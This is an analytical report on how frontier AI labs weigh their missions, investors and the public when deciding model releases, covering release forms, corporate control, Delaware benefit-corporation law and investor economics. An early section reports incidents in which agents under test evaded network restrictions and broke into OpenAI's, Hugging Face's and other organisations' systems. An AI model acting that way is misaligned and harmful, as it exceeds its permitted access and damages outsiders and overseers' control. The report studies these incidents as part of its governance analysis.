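# Whether frontier AI labs' charters, investor interests and public interests can be reconciled in model release decisions

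## What a release decision is and whose interests it affects

A frontier lab is a company that develops some of the most capable AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and, in China, DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI promise in their founding documents to benefit humanity. All six labs have owners who expect a return, and all six make products that can hurt people who never bought them. When a lab decides whether, when and to whom to release a new model, its choice affects its owners' returns, the risk to the public and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, whether the lab keeps its promise.

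Releasing a model means making it available outside the team that built it, which a company can do to different degrees. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted these into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that choosing among them involves a tradeoff between the risk of concentrating power in a few companies and the risk of misuse. Four forms of release matter most for a company deciding about a new model.

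### The forms a release can take

The mildest form of release is internal use, in which staff beyond the original team start working with the model, usually on code or research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats this as a separate stage even though no customer uses the model. It describes sealed test environments during research, then alignment tests (which check whether the model does what its developers intend) and close monitoring once staff use it, and then protection against misuse when outsiders get access.

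Events earlier that year explain the caution. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July, agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the traffic in May but understood it only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. These models were still being tested, so the harm reached outsiders before anyone had decided to release them.

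The next option is restricted release, which gives access only to selected, vetted users. A lab may want feedback from a group small enough to monitor, or it may want trusted users to have a dangerous capability before others do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies the second reason to computer security, arguing that defenders should get time to repair their systems before the capability spreads, because a model that helps defenders find security holes will also help attackers find them.

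With paid public access, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through an app or an API (a way for a customer's software to send it requests). The model stays on servers the lab controls. Researchers call this structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), developers like it because they can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do, and revoke access.

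A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model privately and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. It also notes that "open source" is usually the wrong name for such models, since their developers don't release the training code and data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody can revoke an open-weight release, so the work afterwards shifts to tracking modified copies, for instance by inferring which original a variant descends from. A lab that releases a model only through an API can switch it off, though that does nothing for people it has already harmed.

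### From test results to launch

OpenAI's procedure is a convenient one to follow, because several of its steps are public.

A release decision begins with capability tests, which measure what the model could do if misused or left unsupervised. The lab applies the results to its safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before it goes further. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which required the company to build stronger safeguards before release.

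Outsiders may also examine a lab's models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

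The lab writes up the results in a safety report, and management then considers whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a cross-functional Safety Advisory Group evaluates risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025), but the decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release. If it does not, the lab launches the model and monitors how people use it.

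The people who do the testing can change while the procedure stays the same on paper. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage. At Anthropic, it is hard to tell from the share prospectus who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in it that management must defer to the board on such a question.

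Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which tests to run and whether to class a strange incident as minor, and they settle much of what a recommendation can contain before a chief executive reads it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, moves some of the decision-making earlier by proposing that labs have structured safety documents in hand before they continue certain training runs, though the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Rosenbacke and colleagues also observe that different parties hold the power to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything.

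### Three interests, and the parties inside them

A company's mission is the purpose it states in its charter or founding documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives its mission as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Neither mission is an instruction to delay a release. Anthropic's includes development, and two employees who believe in that mission can disagree about whether a launch serves it.

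Anthropic and OpenAI are each overseen by a body with power over the company and the job of protecting its mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, which does have a financial stake. It owns 26% of the business it oversees, so its charitable budget grows when the shares rise in value.

Investors' interests also vary. Founders and employees hold shares, and members of the public have also held them since Anthropic's listing in November 2026. Some investors are also suppliers. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20. Google, which owns one of Anthropic's main rivals, invested about $10 billion at the same time. A supplier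 can have mixed motives without holding shares. *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (Axios, 2026) describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing. If Anthropic delays a model, SpaceX may lose a little as a supplier but gain as a competitor.

A financial interest in a lab and voting power over it can also be separate. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes. Its seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Employees get a special class of share that carries a few limited votes. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) describes one such vote, which can arise when the board's nominating committee refuses to approve a director chosen by the trust. Employees therefore stand to profit from their shares and can occasionally vote, and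 they are also the first to see test results. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives".

The public includes people who use the model, people who do not, and governments. Users gain from an early launch and bear some of its risks. Non-users bear external costs, meaning harm to people outside the company and its customers that the company does not pay for. Anthropic describes the worst of these harms in its prospectus, warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Investors who object to that risk can decline to buy the shares, but non-users have no similar choice. Delay can also harm the public. A hospital whose software has a security hole, for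 example, is worse off if the model that would have found it is not released.

Governments regulate labs and also depend on them for tools, taxes and sometimes investment returns. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found powerful Chinese state-backed institutions among the company's investors in 2026. A state in that position has an interest in release decisions as both a regulator and an investor.

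### A 90-day request, and four meanings of "reconciled"

Suppose a lab has a new model ready, but its testers ask for 90 more days. The lab has promised the model to customers, and a rival will launch a comparable one in 30 days.

The right decision depends on what the testers are worried about. If they fear that criminals will use the model to break into computers, and the rival's model will be just as useful for this, waiting mostly protects the public for the first 30 days, after which criminals can use the rival's model instead. If they have seen signs that this particular model deceives its users or ignores limits, the rival's launch does not remove that danger, and waiting protects the public for all 90 days. The lab could also give a few vetted customers access during the tests, which would keep some of its promises and limit the exposure. Publishing the weights is the only option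 the lab could not correct on day 60.

People who say that a lab can reconcile its mission, its investors and the public may mean any of four things by it.

They may mean that the same choice is best for everyone. That would be true in the 90-day case if launching now led to a disaster that cost the lab more than the sales it would lose by waiting. This is surely true sometimes, but it depends on the facts, and it becomes less likely as more of the harm falls on people the lab will never compensate.

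Or they may mean that a rule ranks the interests in advance. OpenAI has one, but only for safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, explains that in those decisions OpenAI's directors may consider the mission but not shareholders' financial interests. Under such a rule, the customers' contracts matter only to the extent that they affect the mission. The dispute is then over whether the 90-day request is a safety question, and who decides that.

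In a looser sense, reconciling the interests means that directors weigh them case by case. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. The duty doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so directors could defend waiting 90 days to release a model and, very likely, launching it tomorrow. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the pressure for profit after a stock market listing will test how directors use this discretion.

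Finally, an outside authority can limit the choice, whatever the company prefers. This is the only one of the four that could also bind the rival, which matters when the rival is 30 days away. Some law already exists. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI has also asked governments to strengthen public institutions that can test models before launch. However, a duty to publish a framework does not give an authority the power to block a release, and the 90-day case depends on that power.

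Success in one sense is no evidence of success in another. A board can weigh everything honestly and still leave non-users worse off.

### Who controls the main labs

Whoever controls the company ranks and weighs the interests a release affects, and Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual control structures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, lists Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as ordinary for-profit companies. xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year and gave up the status in May 2024.

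Founders hold the power at these four labs. At two of the parent companies, they hold it through shares that carry extra votes. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both describe a class with ten votes a share, and at SpaceX that class also elects most of the board. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* is a shareholder proposal for Meta to abandon a similar arrangement. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, took in outside money in November 2026 through a partnership he controls, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

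| Lab | Kind of body in control | How it controls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' votes decide the other three | Stokel-Walker |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | It appoints and removes every director | Stokel-Walker |
| Google DeepMind | Two founders of the parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 52.7% of votes (April 2026) | Alphabet |
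| Meta | Founder and chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg holds over 61% of votes | PRI |
| xAI | Chief executive of the parent, SpaceX | Elon Musk held 85.1% of votes before SpaceX's listing (May 2026) | Axios |
| DeepSeek | Founder | Liang Wenfeng holds about 67% of the shares, directly and indirectly | IT之家 |

The split at Anthropic is less settled than its row in the table suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

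Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) makes a reasonable case that founder control lets the board and management focus on the long term. A founder with most of the votes could grant the testers their 90 days without fear of a shareholder revolt, but shareholders also could not overrule a refusal.

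## What company charters promise and what the law requires of directors

"Charter" can refer to two kinds of document. Lawyers use the word for the certificate of incorporation, which a company files with a state (Delaware, for both OpenAI and Anthropic) and which courts enforce. OpenAI also uses it for a page of principles on its website, the OpenAI Charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is in its certificate. The certificate of OpenAI's for-profit company has included OpenAI's mission since 2025, but it does not include the Charter's best-known promise.

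### OpenAI's Charter and its promise to step aside

OpenAI published the Charter in 2018. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subject of the company's mission, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter sets out four principles. First, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Second, it commits to safety research. Third, it says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would achieve too little. Fourth, it promises to cooperate with other institutions, though it expects to publish less of its research as safety concerns grow.

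In its safety principle, OpenAI makes an unusual promise, known as "stop and assist". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It made the promise because it feared a race late in AGI's development that would leave no time for precautions.

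Suppose the lab with the 90-day problem is OpenAI. The promise applies only if the rival is careful, close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, but the rival in the hypothetical just has a comparable model coming out in 30 days. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival is value-aligned, and a company that considers itself the careful one won't often decide that a competitor is too. The rest of the Charter offers support to both sides, since its passage about racing favors the testers and its passage about the cutting edge favors whoever wants to launch.

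Delaware's attorney general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. One condition was that the new for-profit company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment, but pointed out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

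In April 2026, OpenAI published a newer set of principles that omits the Charter's promise to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He didn't specify what would trigger this cooperation or mention giving up a race. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. This goes a little too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and the Delaware condition refers to it.

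OpenAI has reworded the mission statement in its tax returns several times. A US nonprofit has to describe its mission in its annual return, and the tax authority can use this to judge whether the organisation deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI's stated goal was to advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2018 it dropped a line about sharing its plans openly. In 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself. By 2024 it had cut the statement to one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

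*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) presents the removal of the word "safely" as the main change. That word had been there only since 2022, although earlier versions mentioned safe AI, and the 2024 statement is almost exactly the mission in the 2018 Charter. The removal of the reference to financial return seems more important for release decisions. It was the only part of the statement about money, and OpenAI removed it in the last tax return before it restructured to give investors ordinary shares.

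### Anthropic's one clause

Anthropic's stated purpose is shorter and has changed less. Willison (2026) also looked at certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the company's public benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates use the phrase "the long term benefit of humanity" instead, and Anthropic kept that idea when it listed its shares.

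Anthropic's mission clause does not mention releasing models, and it has no counterpart to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. The word "responsible" supports testers who want more time before a release. "Long-term" is harder to apply. Over decades, a 90-day delay does humanity very little harm, which favours waiting. But someone who believes that Anthropic's position in the industry will shape those decades could argue that "long-term" favours protecting that position. The clause allows either answer, so the board has to decide for itself what the mission implies about the launch date.

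### Why launching early might serve the mission

The simplest argument for launching now is that the public benefits sooner. In the 90-day case, the rival launches a comparable model on day 30, so launching now gives the public about 30 days of something it would otherwise lack, plus whatever this model does better than the rival's. Those 30 days could still matter. Altman argues in *Our principles* that as models get better at computer security, people must rapidly use them to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software (code that anyone can inspect and reuse). A restricted release to the people who maintain such systems would provide much of that benefit, but it would miss any small organisation that was overlooked.

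Defenders of early release also say that using a model reveals its faults. OpenAI calls its version of this iterative deployment, which means releasing each level of capability, seeing what happens, and letting society adapt before the next level. Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to publish. He now calls the worry about publishing them misplaced, but says it led the company to iterative deployment, one of its most important discoveries.

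However, GPT-2 was a weak model, and publishing it would have done little harm, even if it was a mistake. A lab can learn from a model's use only if somebody notices the fault and the lab can repair the damage. Customers notice when a model gives wrong answers about their own business, but they are much less likely to notice that it is deceiving them, which may be one of the testers' concerns.

A third argument, a version of which appears in the Charter, is that a lab must stay at the frontier to have any influence over how AI turns out. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. That is a good reason to build such models but a weaker one to release them, since safety researchers can study a model that no customer has. Release helps a lab stay at the frontier because sales pay for the computers that train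 the next model.

If the lab waits, its rival has the better product on the market for 60 days, from day 30 to day 90. A leading lab seems very unlikely to lose its influence in that time, but it might if it waited 60 days longer than its rivals for every model. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators in but will not slow down alone, and that it wants any further measures to apply to the whole industry.

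The problem with this argument is that every lab can use it. If each one launches early to keep its influence over the others, they all launch early and none gains any influence. The argument also assumes that the lab will at some point use its influence in a way that sets back its own interests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a different priority in 2019, when he said the goal was not "to be the ones to build it" but to make sure it went well for the world (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

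### Why waiting might serve it

Releasing a model and delaying it can both do irreversible harm. The argument for waiting usually begins with the fact that a lab can end a delay whenever it likes but can't always undo a launch. But a hospital might permanently lose its patient records to attackers before the model comes out. The argument therefore has to be about how bad the worst outcomes are. Anthropic's own warnings to investors about catastrophe suggest that the worst outcomes of developing and releasing AI are much worse than those of a three-month delay, though much less likely with any one model.

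The 90-day wait is also worthwhile only if a test result could change the decision. A board could reasonably ask the testers which finding would make them advise against the launch, and how likely they think it is. Some kinds of misuse appear only after release, when millions of people try things the testers never thought of. Testers are better placed than users to detect deception, because they can set up situations in which they know the truth and check the model's answers against it.

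Altman's principles include another argument for waiting, which is that the company should err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. Applied strictly, this would hold up every model, because some uncertainty always remains. The testers' request has a 90-day limit, which avoids that problem as long as they don't ask for an extension.

Finally, the people who bear the risk haven't agreed to it. A defender of early release can answer that they haven't agreed to go without the benefits either. Whether that answer works depends on whether it is worse to expose strangers to a danger than to fail to help them. Many people think it is, but someone who only adds up benefits and harms will see no difference. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" is compatible with both views.

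Two directors who both care only about the mission could therefore vote differently on the 90 days without either misreading the charter. The law adds rules about which reasons directors may consider and who can take them to court.

### The duty of an ordinary company's directors

Directors owe their company fiduciary duties, chiefly of care (they must inform themselves before deciding) and of loyalty (they must not put their own interests first). In an ordinary corporation, those duties serve the stockholders. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, describes maximising stockholders' profits as the traditional company's only aim.

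Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors who informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith were trying to serve the company, and judges do not substitute their own view of what would have been more profitable. An AI lab run as an ordinary company therefore faces less legal risk in holding back a model it considers unsafe than jeanne-s (2026) suggests in a guide to the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, which says that such a company couldn't do so without risking legal consequences.

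Under that rule, an ordinary company's board could easily justify waiting the 90 days. A model that deceives customers leads to lawsuits, lost contracts and attention from regulators, so delay can serve the company's financial interests. The board could equally justify launching. But it could not safely wait for the sake of humanity while admitting that the delay would make stockholders poorer even in the long run.

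Directors' ordinary duties become stricter when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his 2022 offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might also have had to weigh whether Musk was the right person to run it.

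### The duty to balance

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation must name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation (section 362). Its board must balance those benefits with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, in no order of priority (section 365).

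In the 90-day case, Anthropic's directors would have to consider lost sales, the people a faulty model might hurt or help, and the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains this duty on its cover page, so stockholders have been told about it.

The same section makes the duty very easy to satisfy. Directors meet it, with respect to stockholders and the company, if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

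To be informed, the directors would have to consider the testers' findings and probably the terms of the customers' contracts before deciding. To be disinterested, they must have no personal conflict, such as owning a large part of the customer waiting for the model. Owning the lab's shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock can vote on a launch and still be legally disinterested.

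The last part of the test excludes only decisions that no sensible person could defend. Delaying a launch would pass, and so would launching immediately if the directors had read the findings and thought the risk tolerable. A board would fail only if it did something like launching, without safeguards or explanation, a model that its own testers had shown could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

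This is the business judgment rule in statutory form, and courts have a new reason for restraint in addition to the usual ones. A judge can compare an ordinary company's decision with a single goal, but for a public benefit corporation would have to decide how many dollars of lost sales equal a given reduction in the chance of a disaster, with no formula in the statute. As jeanne-s reads the law, a plaintiff has to show that directors abandoned one of the three interests altogether or made a trade-off no rational person would make, not just that they pursued the public benefit weakly.

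Section 366 also requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the company's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress and its own assessment of it. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

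Anthropic publishes a *Public Benefit Report* (2026) with five "pillars", each a state of the world the company is working towards. In the first, developers can build and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The others concern legally backed safety practices, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing the benefits. The pillars don't settle the 90-day case any better than the purpose clause does. The testers could cite the first pillar, and the sales department could cite the one about prosperity. If the rival were Chinese, the pillar on democracy, in which democracies hold the lead in AI, would also be an argument for launching.

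### Who can sue, and what they can win

Most people affected by a release have no right to enforce the directors' duty to balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue for the injury under the ordinary law that applies to any company, but can't sue on the ground that the board gave too little weight to humanity's interests.

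Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty of a Delaware public benefit corporation's directors to balance investor and public interests. Section 367 of the state's corporation law requires them to hold a minimum amount of stock on the day they file. The minimum is 2% of all shares for an unlisted company, and the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth for a listed one. Several stockholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

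For a company of Anthropic's size, $2 million in shares is far less than 2% of the company. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 a share and a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2% is $30 billion, or about 360 million shares. At the offer price, $2 million is 24,097 shares, or roughly 0.0001% of the company. A group of 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough to meet the $2 million alternative, at $8,300 per person. If the price had fallen by a fifth when they filed, they would need about 30,100 shares between them.

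OpenAI's stockholders faced a much higher bar to suing when the company restructured. Not For Private Gain's statement values the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, implying a value of $500 billion for the whole company, so 2% of its unlisted shares were worth about $10 billion. jeanne-s objects that this leaves enforcement to the people with the strongest financial reasons not to sue over the mission. That is a fair description of an unlisted lab, but at a listed one, a charity or a few hundred worried citizens could buy enough shares to sue. A hedge fund that thinks the board waited too long to release a model could do the same, since the directors' duty also protects its financial interest.

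Because of an accident of drafting, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't easily use this route. The trust can elect and remove directors, but it holds a single share, which it cannot sell and which gives it no part of the profits. Read literally, section 367 would not let the trust sue on the basis of that share.

The minimum now applies to more kinds of lawsuit. The 2019 version of the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* covered only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. Today's version also covers "any other type of action." Stockholders of an ordinary corporation face no such minimum for derivative suits, as Open Casebook points out. In this respect they have more access to the courts than stockholders of a company with a public mission.

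Even if a derivative suit succeeded, any damages would go to the company, not to people the model had harmed. Damages are also unlikely, because Delaware lets companies include a clause in their certificates that frees directors from paying for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the certificate says otherwise. Directors with such a clause and no conflict would therefore owe no damages for failing to balance interests.

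The remaining remedy is a court order. A judge could declare that the board had failed in its duty, or forbid the launch. To block the launch, stockholders would have to learn of the testers' request for more time, assemble $2 million of stock and persuade a judge before it happened, and companies don't usually disclose such requests. A later order could still make the lab switch off a model on its own servers, but it would achieve nothing if the lab had published the weights.

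### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have a different duty on safety matters. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's certificate to provide that, on "safety and security issues", directors consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". The provision relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, which lets a certificate depart from the usual powers of a board. A court may have to decide how the provision fits with the public benefit corporation statute, which requires directors to balance stockholders' interests with others.

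OpenAI used to put its mission first in everything. Its 2015 certificate stated that the organisation was not for anyone's private gain. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Since October 2025, the mission has come first only on safety and security, including everything the members of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee decide. On other matters, the directors balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain criticises this limit because commerce and mission can also conflict elsewhere, such as in lobbying.

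In the 90-day case, if the testers' request is a safety issue, the rule bars directors from arguing that a delay would lower the share price or disappoint investors before a funding round.

That rule restricts directors but leaves them a lot of room. Every argument for launching early set out above is about the mission, including the one about money. A director can say "we need the revenue, because without it we fall behind and lose our influence over AGI" without mentioning the stockholders' interests. Whether the rule allows this is debatable. A strict reading would treat the argument as a disguised appeal to those interests. A looser reading would treat money as a legitimate means to the mission, as it is for a charity that runs a shop. The wording seems to fit the looser reading better, so the rule can change how directors justify an early launch without changing whether they approve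 it.

It would have more effect if the directors privately agreed that the mission favours waiting. Anthropic's board could then still lawfully decide that the financial loss outweighs the benefit of the tests. OpenAI's directors could not, provided they accept that the request is about safety.

### A charity's duties and the attorney general

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so different rules apply. A charity has no owners and can't distribute profits. Its directors owe their duties to its purpose and to the people it exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is everyone. If a charity owned the model in the 90-day case outright, its directors could delay or cancel the launch, and there would be no investors to object.

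A charity's beneficiaries and donors generally can't sue it either. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues on the public's behalf. Unlike a shareholder suing over the duty to balance, an attorney general doesn't need to own shares and has no investment to protect.

Writers disagree about how far that power extends. Latsonas thinks Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue if OpenAI's for-profit company strayed from its purpose. Not For Private Gain argued in a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general that their authority over the mission reached only the nonprofit's board. Section 367 of the statute supports the group's view. It bars "any action" to enforce the duty to balance unless the plaintiffs hold enough stock, and it makes no exception for the state. An attorney general can still enforce other laws against such a company.

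Enforcement at OpenAI therefore goes through the foundation. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement explains that the attorneys general could act if the foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They can also enforce the agreements they made with OpenAI before the restructuring. In a letter to California's attorney general defending its restructuring plan, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the nonprofit would stay in control and gain money and technology for its own programmes. Nothing similar applies to Anthropic, which was never a charity.

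State officials might not use these powers over a launch date. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but Frazier argues that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to their purposes. An official who wanted to intervene in the 90-day case would also need to understand the test results well enough to contradict the company within weeks.

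The meaning of the Charter's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity is also unclear. Latsonas doubts that a duty so broad can constrain anyone. In the for-profit company, it is hardly a fiduciary duty in the legal sense, because under the statute directors owe no duty to the beneficiaries as such. The closest duty that a court could enforce is the foundation's duty to its charitable purpose.

### What the legal form changes in practice

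Latsonas writes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires, and jeanne-s cites a finding that no stockholder has successfully sued to protect a public benefit mission. The lack of successful suits probably means that they are expensive and hard to win, though it could mean that directors have behaved well. The best-known case about an AI lab's mission, Musk's suit against OpenAI, concerned OpenAI's promises as a nonprofit, and a federal jury ruled against Musk in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

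Few public benefit corporations have listed shares. The Associated Press gives the examples of Warby Parker, which sells glasses, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than the labs. Veeva went public as an ordinary company and converted in 2021. We can infer little from these companies about how a lab's board would act, because a glasses maker, for example, rarely has to choose between its profits and the safety of people who aren't its customers.

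Critics think the form mostly helps a company's reputation. Greg Curtis, who directs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that it can become "greenwashing", where a company carries on as usual while people believe it is doing good. He also worries that managers with several goals can always find one that justifies what they did. His criticism carries some weight because Patagonia is one of the form's best-known successes.

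Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure the benefit of their work, even though many sincerely believe it is good for humanity. A board with that sincere belief would easily pass the statutory test, which requires directors to be informed and free of conflicts but does not separately require them to be right.

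In practice, the public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors who want to spend money on the mission. An ordinary company's board has to justify a 90-day release delay as good for business, while a public benefit corporation's board can give its actual reason. The same freedom also protects a board that wants to launch. Stockholders tend to dislike the form, according to the Associated Press, because it shifts power from them to the board.

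Gadinis thinks the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure. Listed companies have to disclose more, and investors and journalists will ask Anthropic questions that it has commercial reasons to answer. These pressures may work for matters a company reports regularly, such as how it tests its models, but they would work less well for a week-long disagreement between testers and managers that ended in a launch.

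## What investors gain and lose when a release is delayed

When a lab delays a model, it postpones some sales and loses others for good. Postponed sales matter little to investors, since at an assumed interest rate of 10% a year, $1 billion that arrives 90 days late is worth about $23 million less than if it arrived on time. Lost sales matter much more, because a customer who moves to a rival during the delay may still be there years later.

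### How a release date affects sales

Labs charge monthly or other regular subscription fees, most often monthly, and usage fees based on how much work the model does. Subscribers may keep paying for the old model during a delay. Usage income can fall faster because developers can start sending requests to another company's model within hours.

How many customers leave depends on how long a technical lead lasts and how hard it is to switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) at six to 12 months. At that rate, a model held back for 90 days loses between 16% and 29% of its lead before it goes on sale. But PitchBook thinks Anthropic's customers stay because many have built Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so deeply into their systems that a better model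 elsewhere wouldn't be enough to make them move.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 partly support this view. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz considers poor by the company's standards. He mainly blames competition, since people disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, but he notes that others blame seasonal effects. Weaker models apparently slowed Anthropic's growth without reversing it.

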